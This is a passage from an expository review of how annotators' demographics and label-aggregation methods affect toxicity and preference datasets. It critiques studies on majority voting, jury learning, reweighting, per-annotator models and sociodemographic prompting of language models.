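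Davani and colleagues tested for mediation directly and concluded that Care and Purity (a concern with avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination) partly explain why offensiveness ratings differ between regions. The estimated effect through Care was only 0.034 points, while average ratings ranged from 0.80 in both Oceania and the region that includes China to 1.19 in Arab countries. The paper gives a single estimate for all eight regions, so it is hard to say how much of the gap between any two regions Care explains.

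The test also assumes that nothing else affects both moral scores and offensiveness ratings, but a tendency to choose higher numbers on any scale could affect both. When Davani and colleagues later sorted the D3CODE participants by their moral values, the cluster that agreed most with all the values came mainly from India's cultural region, Sub-Saharan Africa and Arab countries. The cluster that agreed least with most of them came mainly from Western Europe, Oceania and the region that includes China. This could reflect real moral differences or different habits in answering surveys. Such habits probably don't fully explain the mediation result, since they should have affected all six moral values and the researchers found significant mediation for only two.

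Researchers could reduce these problems by reporting each group difference with and without attitudes in the regression. They could also ask about attitudes in a separate session, some time before the labelling, so that neither task influences the other. A practitioner deciding whether to recruit more Black annotators needs the difference from a regression that adjusts for confounders but leaves out attitudes, because new annotators bring their experiences and beliefs with them.

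Recruiting annotators by attitude rather than by group would be more direct but harder to justify and carry out. People may hide racist or sexist beliefs if they know their answers affect whether they get work. Practitioners would also have to decide which beliefs to include. Few would deliberately balance a hate speech project between people who hold racist beliefs and people who reject them, but a pool recruited without asking about beliefs may contain both in unknown proportions.

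## What majority votes and training do to group differences

A model usually learns from one label per item, not from individual ratings. The rule that combines the ratings into that label can hide or exaggerate a group's interpretation before training starts, and training can then change the difference between groups again.

### How a majority vote hides a minority reading

Suppose that 13% of an annotator pool belong to a group whose members all see a comment as toxic, that nobody else does, and that a practitioner draws five annotators at random. The majority label is "toxic" only if at least three of the five come from the group. If p is the group's share of the pool, the probability of this is

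10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to pick three and four people out of five. With p = 0.13, the result is 0.018. Among 1,000 such comments, about 13% of the individual ratings would be "toxic", but only about 18 comments would be labeled toxic by majority vote.

Assigning more annotators to each comment makes this worse. With 15 per comment, the chance of a "toxic" label falls to about 0.02%, because a larger panel's majority is more likely to match the pool's. Publishing the individual labels helps only when someone from the group rated the comment, and about half of five-person panels would have no member of the group.

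If the group makes up half the pool, the chance of a "toxic" label rises to 50%. But the label then depends on which five people see the comment, so two nearly identical comments can easily get opposite labels. The contradiction acts as noise when a model is trained on them.

Groups rarely differ so completely. The table repeats the calculation for partial differences.

| Group members who find the comment toxic | Other annotators who do | "Toxic" label if the group is 13% of the pool | If it is 50% of the pool | If all five annotators are members |
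|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.8% | 50.0% | 100% |
| 70% | 10% | 4.2% | 31.7% | 83.7% |
| 70% | 40% | 38.7% | 59.3% | 83.7% |

A majority vote can also enlarge a difference between groups. In the last row, individual members and outsiders differ by 30 percentage points. A panel of only outsiders would choose "toxic" 31.7% of the time, so separate panels of members and outsiders would differ by 52 points. Studies that compare one group's majority label with another's can therefore overstate how much individuals in the two groups disagree.

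### Whose labels match the majority least

Prabhakaran and colleagues found that Black annotators of a sentiment dataset agreed slightly less with the majority label than White annotators did. Agreement did not differ significantly between men and women or among political groups, although moderates had a slightly higher average kappa (0.42) than conservatives (0.40) or liberals (0.38).

Agreement with the majority varied much more between individuals than between racial groups. Within each group, the kappas had a standard deviation of about 0.26, five times the gap between Black and White annotators' averages. About a third of the annotators had very low agreement with the majority, as did 27 of the 82 people who labelled Reddit comments for disgust in another dataset. Some may have had unusual views and others may have been careless. Kappa is also unstable when a label is rare, as the emotion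 labels were.

The racial gap was significant (p = 0.03), but the test may overstate the evidence. Its published degrees of freedom imply 2,390 scores, although the dataset had only 1,481 annotators. If the analysis counted some people more than once, the true p-value would be higher.

### Classifiers trained on different groups' labels

Changing the annotators can change the labels, a trained model's outputs for the same text, or the difference in the model's error rates between groups. The sentiment study that reweighted annotators by age and gender changed only the labels used to score its models. Goyal and colleagues trained a model on each rater pool's labels.

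Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh (2020), in *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators' Demographic Characteristics*, also trained separate classifiers on each group's labels. They used Wikipedia comments that crowdworkers had labelled for personal attacks, and compared annotators by gender, first language, age and education. For each comparison, they kept only comments that at least six people from each group had labelled, so both groups' classifiers learned from the same comments. For each comment, they drew six annotators from each group, plus a mixed panel with three from each, and combined the labels within each set of six.

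They trained 20 copies of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, for each group. The table shows their average F1 scores.

| Training labels from | First group's test labels | Second group's test labels | Mixed test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.850 | 0.855 | 0.829 |
| Women | 0.846 | 0.859 | 0.838 |
| Native English speakers | 0.814 | 0.818 | 0.816 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.768 | 0.786 | 0.764 |
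| Annotators younger than 30 | 0.853 | 0.833 | 0.863 |
| Annotators older than 30 | 0.858 | 0.870 | 0.883 |
| High school or less | 0.885 | 0.861 | 0.873 |
| More than high school | 0.839 | 0.830 | 0.839 |

On the mixed labels, the scores of classifiers trained on men's and women's labels did not differ significantly (p = 0.83). The differences for first language, age and education were all significant (p ≤ 0.001).

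For the three significant traits, the classifiers did not each do best on their own group's test labels, as they should have if they had learned that group's standards. Classifiers trained on native speakers' labels matched even the non-native speakers' labels better than classifiers trained on non-native speakers' own labels did. The same was true of the labels of older annotators and of those with less education. Only the gender comparison shows the expected pattern, with a negligible advantage of 0.004.

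A simpler explanation, at least for language and education, is that one group's labels produced a more sensitive classifier. Classifiers trained on labels from native speakers, or from people with less education, caught more attacks on every test set than those trained on the comparison group's labels, and recognised harmless comments about as well. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (2021) reports that native English speakers labelled 5.1% more comments toxic than non-native speakers, and people over 30 labelled 2.5% more toxic than younger people. Labels like these would give a classifier more positive examples to learn from. Al Kuwatly and colleagues suggest that native speakers are better at recognising attacks. They may be, but a difference in strictness could produce much the same result.

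The p-values show only that the classifiers differ reliably in this dataset. They don't show that another pool of native and non-native speakers would produce the same gap, because the annotators were reselected for each of the 20 classifiers but always from the same pool and for the same comments.

### Chatbots trained on different groups' ratings

A more recent experiment tested whether raters' identity affects the text that language models write. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five chatbot responses to prompts about gender and rated them for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness. They gave 27,375 ratings of 1,761 responses in total. The responses came from a model without safety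 filters, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person.

In a regression with an intercept for each participant, men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 0.82 times women's. This is an 18% reduction in odds, although the paper describes it as men rating responses "18% less toxic". If 30% of women agreed that a response was toxic, about 26% of otherwise similar men would agree. Black participants' odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 1.44 times White participants', and conservatives' odds were 1.27 times liberals'. Toxicity ratings did not differ significantly between Black and White participants or between conservatives and liberals.

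The regressions tested 70 coefficients in all. The gender difference in toxicity (p = 0.002) would remain significant after a Holm correction for the 14 toxicity coefficients, but not after one for all 70.

Ali and colleagues then trained seven small models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on feedback from matched groups that supplied equal numbers of ratings. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a model more likely to write the better-rated of two responses. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the models' responses for toxicity from 0 to 1 and marked emotional awareness as present or absent.

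| Feedback compared | Quality measured | Average difference between the models | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Toxicity | 0.035 lower with women's feedback | 0.002 |
| Liberals and conservatives | Emotional awareness | 0.049 higher with liberals' feedback | 0.010 |
| White and Black raters | Emotional awareness | 0.046 higher with White raters' feedback | 0.001 |

The paper summarises these as gaps of 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points, which differ slightly from the table because of rounding. Each set of feedback affected only the quality it covered. For instance, training on women's toxicity ratings did not significantly change emotional awareness.

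#### Small training sets and different responses

Each response had only 3.1 raters on average, and far fewer from the smaller groups. The 138 Black participants gave at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness, which also capped the size of the matched White training set. If the survey assigned responses at random, Black participants rated only about a third of the 1,761 responses. Unlike Al Kuwatly and colleagues' classifiers, the "White" and "Black" models were therefore trained largely on different responses, and some of the gap between the two models could come from that difference.

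Agreement within groups was also low. For toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters. Each response had few ratings, so a different sample of people from the same group could have produced a noticeably different training set.

The p-values do not account for this. They are calculated from the pooled results of seven models trained on data from the same participants, so they measure whether the effect is consistent across models. A useful check would be to split one group's raters at random, train a model on each half's ratings, and see whether the two models also differ by 4 or 5 points.

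#### Whose standard defines improvement?

The choice of judge matters as much as the size of the sample. "Higher emotional awareness" means that GPT-4o-mini more often labeled responses as emotionally aware. If its standard is closer to White liberals' than to Black or conservative raters', models trained on White liberals' feedback will score higher even if every model serves its own raters equally well. Two human experts checked 50 responses, and their labels matched GPT-4o-mini's about 85% of the time, but this shows only that their standards were similar to GPT-4o-mini's.

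The results for Black raters are particularly hard to interpret. These raters gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, yet training on their feedback led to lower scores. Higher ratings alone should not cause this, since DPO uses only which response in a pair was rated higher. Black raters may have preferred different responses, or their training set may have contained pairs that were less useful. The researchers would have needed Black and White participants to rate responses from both models to find out whether the "Black" model was worse for Black users.

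#### Keeping every rating

Technical choices had larger effects than the raters' demographics. Ali and colleagues trained models on five versions of the toxicity data and compared each model with the untrained one.

| How the training data handled disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rating picked at random | −0.146 |
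| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than a majority vote did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a useful signal. However, averaging also leaves one label per response and did nearly as well, so preserving disagreement may matter less than using everyone's rating. With about three raters and a five-point scale, ratings often tie for most common, and the researchers broke these ties at random. This may be why a majority vote did little better than one random rating. The version that kept only responses on which raters agreed probably did worst because it was so small. Raters disagreed on about 85% of responses, which left roughly 260.

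Five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.198 for yes-or-no ratings. The researchers made the yes-or-no set by converting the five-point ratings and dropping the neutral ones, so it had less data as well as less detail.

Neither comparison shows that the resulting model was fairer to any group. Both measure how far the average toxicity score fell by GPT-4o-mini's standard.

### Models that predict each annotator's label

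One alternative to a majority vote is to postpone it until after the model has made its predictions. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, built a model that needs only the texts, each annotator's labels and an anonymous ID for each annotator. It works as follows:

1. BERT turns a text into a list of 768 numbers that represent its content. All annotators share this part of the model.
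2. A separate output layer for each annotator uses those numbers to predict that person's label.
3. During training, the model adjusts an annotator's layer only for texts that the annotator labelled, while the shared part learns from everyone.
4. For a new text, the model predicts a label for every annotator. The practitioner can take a majority vote, apply another rule or look at how much the predictions differ.

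Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tested it on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 people had labelled for hate speech. Against the majority label, its F1 score was 59.5, compared with 57.3 for an ordinary classifier. It scored higher because it raised fewer false alarms, with 59% of its "hate" predictions correct, compared with 50% for the ordinary classifier. But it caught 60% of the hateful posts, down from 69%, and some platforms would rather accept more false alarms than miss those posts.

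The model did better than the ordinary classifier on two of six emotion labelling tasks and worse on the other four. When the researchers kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels each, it did better on four and worse on two, though the ranges of scores overlapped. The method is therefore better suited to projects where a few people each label a lot of text than to projects with thousands of occasional workers.

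Its clearest benefit was in estimating uncertainty. On the hate speech data and nearly all the emotion tasks, disagreement among the predicted labels tracked disagreement among real annotators better than standard confidence measures did. A platform could send the posts with the most predicted disagreement to human moderators.

The researchers did not test whether the model served any demographic group better. If a practitioner takes a majority vote of the predictions, a group that makes up 13% of the annotators will be outvoted again. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) proposes predicting labels for clusters of annotators who tend to agree, which takes less training than modelling each annotator separately. The paper reports better performance than both majority voting and models of individual annotators. Clusters can capture views shared across demographic groups, but because they are based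 on agreement rather than demographics, they do not guarantee that any particular group's views will be represented.

### Choosing a jury

Jury learning lets a practitioner decide openly whose views should count. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained their system on Kumar and colleagues' toxicity ratings of 107,620 comments, on a scale from 0 to 4. The system needs each annotator's ratings and demographics. A practitioner then specifies a jury, for example six women and six men, with three people from each of four racial groups.

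For each new comment, the system draws 12 annotators who fit the description and predicts how each would rate it. The predictions combine what the system has learned about the text, the individual and the individual's groups, much as a film recommendation service predicts a viewer's ratings. The system averages the 12 ratings, repeats this with other matching juries (100 in the researchers' test) and returns the median. It also shows how often the juries disagreed, and can search for the smallest change in membership that would reverse the verdict.

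The table shows the average distance between predicted and actual ratings on comments the system had not seen.

| Annotators | Standard classifier | Jury learning |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Black | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| White | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Hispanic | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Asian | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Men | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Women | 0.86 | 0.60 |

The gap in error between Black and Asian annotators, as judged by the annotators themselves, fell from 0.29 to 0.03 points. This does not show that Black annotators shared one view, because a standard classifier would also make larger errors for a group whose members disagreed more among themselves.

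A version of the system that was given annotators' demographic groups but not their individual histories had an average error of 0.81. Demographics therefore accounted for about a third of the improvement over the standard classifier, and information about individuals accounted for the rest.

Gordon and colleagues also asked online moderators to design juries for a hypothetical platform. The 16 juries they could analyse had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original pool, and their verdicts differed from the standard classifier's on 13.6% of comments. Some of those differences may come from the new type of model rather than the new juries. Running the same model with a jury that matched the original pool would separate the two effects.

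Jury members are predictions of how real annotators would rate a comment, based on their past ratings. The annotators themselves never see the new comment and can't explain their views or object to how the system represents them. The system also can't fill seats for groups with too few annotators. The practitioner chooses the jury and can exclude a group as easily as include it. Gordon and colleagues recommend publishing the jury's make-up so that people affected by its decisions can challenge it.

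### Predicting the targeted group's view

A fixed jury may not suit some comments. A jury chosen for posts about race might know little about insults aimed at disabled people. Gordon and colleagues' system allows rules that change the jury by topic, but someone has to write those rules. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) describes a model that identifies the relevant group on its own.

The model learns from individual ratings of how offensive texts are. For a new text, it predicts which group the text might target and how individual annotators would rate the text, then combines these predictions to estimate how members of the targeted group would rate it. For the sentence about Asians and kung fu, it should identify Asian people as the target and estimate Asian annotators' ratings. A practitioner could then see when the targeted group is likely to disagree with the majority.

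The model was 22% better than one that ignored individual annotators at predicting individual ratings, 33% better at predicting how much annotators would disagree, and 22% better at predicting the targeted group's combined rating. These gains in predictive accuracy don't establish whether the targeted group's rating should decide what happens to a post. If the model misidentifies the group a post targets, it will estimate the wrong people's views. It also can't recover a group's view from training data that contains too few annotators from that group.

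### Reweighting annotators to match a population

Survey researchers often have samples that do not match the population, and they correct for this by giving more weight to people from under-represented groups. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, apply the same idea to annotators. Their method needs each label, the annotator's group and the group's share of the target population. A group's weight is

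w = P / S

where P is its share of the population and S is its share of the annotators.

Suppose groups A and B each make up half the population, but six of a tweet's nine annotators belong to A and three to B. Each group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the annotators, which gives 0.5 / 0.667 = 0.75 for A and 0.5 / 0.333 = 1.5 for B. Multiplying both weights by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so the practitioner keeps A's labels and copies each of B's labels once. The training set then has six labels from each group for this tweet, and any ordinary classifier can learn from it.

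Eckman and colleagues tested this with simulated annotators. They took 3,000 real tweets with many labels each and created one type of annotator who was less likely than the real annotators to call a tweet offensive and another who was more likely. The difference from the real annotators ranged from 5 to 30 percentage points.

They measured calibration, which is how closely a model's predicted probability matches the share of people who would call a tweet offensive. Models trained on unbalanced labels became less well calibrated as the two types differed more. Models trained on the reweighted labels were about as well calibrated as those trained on a balanced pool. F1 scores, however, hardly differed between the training sets.

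For example, suppose a population is split equally between types A and B, and 10% of type A and 70% of type B would call a tweet offensive. The population share is then 40%, whereas the expected share among six A and three B annotators is 30%. A model trained on their labels would underestimate the share by ten points, but it would still give the right majority label, "not offensive", because both shares are below 50%. The error would matter to a platform that ranks posts by risk or removes them at a different cut-off, such as 35%.

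The method did not improve results for hate speech over the full set of tweets, probably because the label was rare. It did seem to help on tweets the annotators disagreed on.

Copying labels adds no new people, so if one of B's three annotators is careless or unusual, that person's mistakes count twice. Reweighting also works only if the chosen traits are related to the labels, and the evidence in earlier sections suggests that age, gender and race are often only weakly related to them. The simulation was designed so that group membership caused all the systematic differences.

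Matching the population also doesn't protect a minority from being outvoted. In the example at the start of this section, the group was 13% of the pool. If it is also 13% of the population, reweighting gives it a weight of 1 and changes nothing. A well-calibrated model would at least predict a 13% chance that a person finds the comment toxic, which a majority label would hide. Someone would still have to decide whether 13% is enough to act on.

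### Which effects each study measured

| Study | Effect measured |
|---|---|
| Prabhakaran and colleagues | Labels: how well each group's ratings matched the majority |
| Al Kuwatly and colleagues | Outputs: performance of classifiers trained on each group's labels, including against each group's test labels |
| Ali and colleagues | Labels: differences between groups' ratings. Outputs: toxicity and emotional awareness of the trained models' responses |
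| Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues | Outputs: accuracy and uncertainty, without demographic groups |
| Gordon and colleagues | Outputs: verdicts that changed. Error rates: prediction errors for each group of annotators |
| *When the Majority is Wrong* | Errors in predicting the targeted group's ratings |
| Eckman and colleagues | Outputs: calibration and accuracy with simulated groups |

The error rates in the table concern people who judge texts, not people who write them. Jury learning could predict Black annotators' ratings very accurately and still flag too many harmless posts in AAE, if Black annotators also rate those posts as toxic or if the training data contains few such posts. Testing for this would require a separate set of posts whose writers' dialect or race is known and whose labels the researchers have good reason to trust.

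### Preference datasets with rater profiles

All of these remedies require individual ratings, and most also require information about who gave them. Datasets for training chatbots have begun to include both. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and language models, with 68,371 scored responses. Each score links to a profile of the participant, who also described in their own words how they wanted an AI system to behave. The participants came from 75 countries and included 300 people from the United Kingdom and 300 from the United States, with each of these two samples matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity.

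Even a representative sample can include too few people from some groups to compare them well. A representative sample of 300 Americans would include about 39 Black participants. PRISM participants also had their own conversations, so a difference between two groups' scores could reflect what they asked about as well as how they judged the answers.

Researchers now use PRISM to study personalised models, which learn from one user's preferences. *PRISM-X* (2026) builds on it to test personalised fine-tuning with human and simulated users, and notes that few other datasets have the information this requires. Personalisation avoids majority voting when a response affects only the person who receives it. It is less useful for moderating a public forum, where the platform has to make one decision about each post for everyone.

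More diverse raters are also of limited use if they have to choose between nearly identical responses. Ali and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and others, who compared 21 language models with 15,000 people in five countries and found that the models' preferences varied much less than the people's. If every response reflects similar values, people who disagree with those values can't show it in their ratings. Zhang and others therefore propose ways to generate more varied responses.

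## Predicting an annotator's labels from demographics

Modelling each annotator separately takes many labels per person. Predicting people's labels from their age, gender, race and education would take fewer. If this worked, a practitioner could estimate how Black women in their fifties would rate a comment without asking any of them. Researchers have tried it with classifiers trained on annotators' profiles and with language models prompted to answer as a particular kind of person. Most have found that demographics predict an individual's labels poorly.

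### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) give an example in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*: even if White annotators label AAE as toxic more often on average, a particular White annotator may not.

A real difference between groups can be useless for predicting individual labels. Kumar and colleagues found that LGBTQ participants had 1.64 times the odds of other participants of calling a comment toxic. If 30% of other people call a comment toxic, about 41% of otherwise similar LGBTQ people would. Most people in both groups would call it not toxic, so that is the best guess for any individual, LGBTQ or not. But a practitioner who used the 30% figure to estimate the share of LGBTQ people who find the comment toxic would be about 11 percentage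 points too low.

### Adding groups to a model of individuals

Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether demographics add anything to what a model learns from a person's own labels. They took 111,780 of Kumar and colleagues' toxicity ratings, from 5,002 people, and started with the model from *Dealing with Disagreements*, which has a separate output layer for each annotator. They added a layer for each demographic group, shared by all its members. In a control version, they shuffled people among the groups at random. The control has as many parameters as the real version but no demographic information, so comparing the two shows whether a gain comes from demographics or just from a larger model.

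| Annotators | F1, individual layers only | F1, with real groups | F1, with shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Non-binary | 56.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 |
| Aged 18–24 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Aged 25–34 | 66.7 | 66.6 | 66.9 |

None of the differences were significant, and the same was true for education and sexual orientation.

This result doesn't establish that demographics are irrelevant, because the model had already learned from about 17 ratings per person on average, and those ratings may reflect whatever the person's group has in common. The experiment can't show how useful demographics are for predicting the labels of someone whose earlier labels are unavailable. It also used only one demographic characteristic at a time.

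### Profiles that work like ID numbers

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, addressed both limits. They combined five datasets with 147,297 ratings from 2,614 Americans, covering intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a language model from 2024, to predict each rating. One version received only the text. Others also received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary ID number, or both.

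When the test used new texts but annotators from the training data, profiles improved the predictions on all five tasks. ID numbers improved them much more, and adding a profile to an ID brought no substantial further gain. When the test used annotators who were not in the training data, neither profiles nor ID numbers made a noticeable difference. An ID number can't help predict the ratings of someone new to the model, but a profile should have helped if the model had learned how people with certain characteristics tend to rate.

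To find out what the model had learned instead, the researchers compared annotators with common profiles to those with unique ones. In the offensiveness data, 17 people were White women in their fifties with a college degree, but only one was an Asian man in his early forties with a graduate degree. Profiles improved predictions mainly for annotators with unique profiles. The model had apparently used these profiles to identify individuals and reproduce their habits. The researchers also suggest that people with rare profiles may have had experiences that shape their ratings more strongly. With one person per profile, the data can't separate this effect from personal habit.

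The models may have failed with new annotators because they were trained on too few people. The offensiveness model was trained on 183 people and the safety model on 86, so both training sets included very few members of most groups. This explanation is less convincing for sentiment, where the model was trained on 1,036 people and still gained almost nothing from demographics, although all of those people were over 50.

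### Studies that found a gain

Other researchers have found demographics useful. Gordon and colleagues' jury system predicted ratings better than a standard classifier, even when given only annotators' demographic groups. However, the standard classifier was trained on combined labels, so part of the gain may come from training on individual ratings. *When the Majority is Wrong* found that, compared with using the text alone, adding demographics improved predictions of individual ratings, while adding annotators' ID numbers made them worse. Orlikowski and colleagues' 2025 paper does not resolve the conflict, but suggests that differences between datasets or model designs may explain it.

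Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) argue in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* that earlier work used too few annotator characteristics. They added politics, sexuality and several others. Their method turns each annotator's profile into a list of numbers. During training, it moves two annotators' lists closer together if they gave a text the same label, and further apart if they disagreed. A classifier then combines the profile with the text to predict that annotator's label. They tested the method on Kumar and colleagues' data and a hate speech dataset.

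The best result used Sentence-BERT, a model that converts sentences into numbers, to represent the text. The table compares it with two alternatives.

| Text representation | Hate speech F1, text only | Hate speech F1, with profile | Toxicity F1, text only | Toxicity F1, with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 0.415 | 0.725 | 0.486 | 0.645 |
| BERT | 0.698 | 0.708 | 0.593 | 0.629 |
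| RoBERTa | 0.702 | 0.710 | 0.613 | 0.645 |

With BERT or RoBERTa, the text-only model did far better, and the large gain on hate speech nearly disappeared. A gain of about 0.03 on toxicity remained, but it may not come from the profiles, because the text-only model was trained on majority labels and the other model on individual ratings.

The researchers also split the data by text, so nearly every annotator in the hate speech test had supplied training labels. Many of their profiles were probably unique. Age, gender and education, with race and sexuality reduced to two categories each, allow 576 combinations. Adding politics raises the number into the thousands, and there were only about 2,300 annotators. The method could therefore have used the profiles to identify individual annotators, as in the 2025 study. Testing it on new annotators would show whether it did.

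Zhang and Çöltekin attribute the 2023 null result to the model's separate layer for each annotator, which had too few ratings to learn from. This is plausible, but the 2025 study had no such layers and still found no gain for new annotators.

They also ranked the characteristics by how often annotators with similar lists of numbers shared them. In the hate speech data, these annotators shared an education level 2.6 times as often as chance would predict, but shared a race only 1.2 times as often. This doesn't show that education affects labels more than race does, because two random annotators already had the same race 69% of the time, so the ratio for race could not exceed about 1.5. The lists are also built from the profiles, so people with the same education start out with something in common.

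### Baseline, shift and residual

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, propose that studies disagree partly because most of them test predictions for individuals. They divide each label into three parts:

yᵢⱼ = c(xᵢ) + δ(xᵢ, zⱼ) + εᵢⱼ

Here yᵢⱼ is 1 if annotator j calls item i offensive and 0 if not. The baseline, c(xᵢ), is the share of a broad population who would call the item offensive. The demographic shift, δ(xᵢ, zⱼ), is the share among people with demographic profile zⱼ minus the baseline. The individual residual, εᵢⱼ, is whatever the profile doesn't predict, including personal taste and careless mistakes.

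Suppose 30% of all people find a comment offensive, but 40% of people with a certain profile do. The baseline is 0.3 and the shift is 0.1. Someone with that profile who calls the comment offensive has a residual of 0.6, and someone who doesn't has a residual of −0.4. Both residuals are much larger in magnitude than the shift.

Averaging shrinks the residuals. If they are independent and each has variance σ², the average residual of n people has variance σ²/n. When a model predicts the average label of n people, its expected squared error is

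(error in the baseline and shifts) + σ²/n

A better profile can reduce only the first part. In the three datasets that Wang and colleagues used, two people labeling the same item agreed 63% to 71% of the time. For yes-or-no labels, the variance is half the rate of disagreement, so σ² is about 0.16. Suppose adding profiles cuts the first part from 0.02 to 0.01.

| People averaged | σ²/n | Total error without profiles | Total error with profiles | Reduction |
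|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 6% |
| 16 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 33% |
| 100 | 0.0016 | 0.0216 | 0.0116 | 46% |

The same improvement is barely visible for individuals but nearly halves the error for a group of 100.

Demographic differences in the three datasets were small. No single characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation in labels for the same item in D3CODE, 2.6% in POPQUORN, or 1.7% in DICES. Agreement rates differed by at most 3.1 percentage points between pairs of annotators from the same group and pairs from different groups. Combinations of characteristics could explain somewhat more of the variation.

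Wang and colleagues asked nine language models to predict labels without a profile, with a profile, and with a profile plus an instruction to reason about how the annotator's group would read the text. The table reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on offensive labels and its accuracy on inoffensive labels, so guessing scores 50%.

| Measure | No profile | Profile | Profile and reasoning |
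|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy for individuals | 58.7% | 58.9% | 58.8% |
| Squared error for group averages | 0.263 | 0.230 | 0.235 |
| Squared error for the population average | 0.191 | 0.132 | 0.128 |

Profiles barely improved predictions for individuals but cut the population error by about a third. Four smaller models trained on the task showed a similar pattern. With profiles and reasoning, their population error fell from 0.120 to 0.075, while their accuracy for individuals dropped slightly.

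### Group knowledge or a better baseline?

Unexpectedly, the largest drop in error was in predicting the population average. Group shifts are measured from that average, so they should roughly cancel out across the population. Knowing how groups differ should therefore improve predictions of group averages but hardly affect predictions of the population average.

The way Wang and colleagues calculated the population average may partly explain this. Without a profile, a model receives the same prompt for every annotator. If it always picks its most likely answer, it predicts that either everyone or nobody will find the item offensive. With profiles, its answers can vary, so their average can fall somewhere in between. Suppose that 30% of people find a comment offensive. A model that answers "no" for everyone has a squared error of 0.3², or 0.09. A model that answers "yes" for a random fifth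 of the annotators has a squared error of 0.1², or 0.01, even though its answers contain no information about who objects.

Other results in the paper support this explanation. The researchers had the models estimate what share of people would find each item offensive. Without profiles, the error of these estimates was 0.065, about half the error from averaging the models' yes-or-no answers with profiles. The researchers also trained BERT on individual labels without profiles. Its population error was 0.120 when they averaged its yes-or-no answers but 0.029 when they used its predicted probabilities. Adding profiles barely changed the error from probabilities (0.028 or 0.030, depending on the method).

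Profiles did reduce the error in the language models' stated shares, from 0.065 to about 0.050 after averaging over annotators. Wang and colleagues suggest that a profile makes a model less likely to assume that everyone agrees. The models put the share below 10% for 37% of items without profiles and about 26% with them, while the true share was below 10% for 17% of items. Profiles thus improved the models' baseline estimates, but randomly chosen profiles might improve them just as much. The paper has no comparison with shuffled profiles like the one in the 2023 study, so it can't show how much of the gain depends on giving the right profile.

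Models that reasoned about the annotator's profile were better at predicting which groups tend to find texts more offensive in general. For particular pairs of texts and groups, they predicted the direction of the shift less than four percentage points better than chance, and only when they were prompted rather than trained. When the researchers replaced a model's predicted shifts with shifts from random items, the final predictions were often just as good or better. The models therefore seem to capture a little about group differences, but most of the fall in population error probably has other causes.

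### Early studies of sociodemographic prompting

Sociodemographic prompting means giving a language model a person's demographic profile and asking it to label as that person would. It requires no training data, so it is tempting for practitioners without annotators from some groups.

Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, tested 17 models on seven datasets. A typical prompt gave a gender, race, age range, education level and political affiliation, and asked how such a person would rate a text. Profiles changed up to 80% of a model's answers and raised accuracy by up to eight points, but the results varied greatly with the model and the wording of the prompt. Only two of the datasets came with annotators' profiles. The researchers used profiles from one of those two for the other five, so gains on those five can't come from information about the people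 who labelled them. Combining the answers to several prompts may have raised accuracy by itself. On the two datasets with real profiles, two models' accuracy at predicting individual ratings rose by one to four points.

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, explain why large gains are unlikely. In regressions on ten sets of annotations, annotators' recorded demographics, attitudes and behaviour accounted for at most 10.6% of the variation in ratings. The same kinds of information accounted for 72% of the variation in presidential votes in a 2012 US election survey. Language models given profiles of survey respondents imitated them well when the profiles strongly predicted their answers, but the profiles had little effect when they were weak predictors. When GPT-4 received annotators' profiles, its chance-corrected agreement with individual annotators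 rose from 0.12 to 0.20 for irony but fell from 0.24 to 0.20 for toxicity.

*Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* tested nine models on POPQUORN. When the prompt didn't include a demographic profile, the models' ratings were closer to White annotators' average ratings than to Black or Asian annotators'. Some of this gap may again be because averages are noisier for small groups. Naming the group in the prompt didn't consistently help. It made GPT-3.5 better at predicting how offensive Black annotators found a comment but worse at predicting how polite they found an email.

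### Adding more details to the profile

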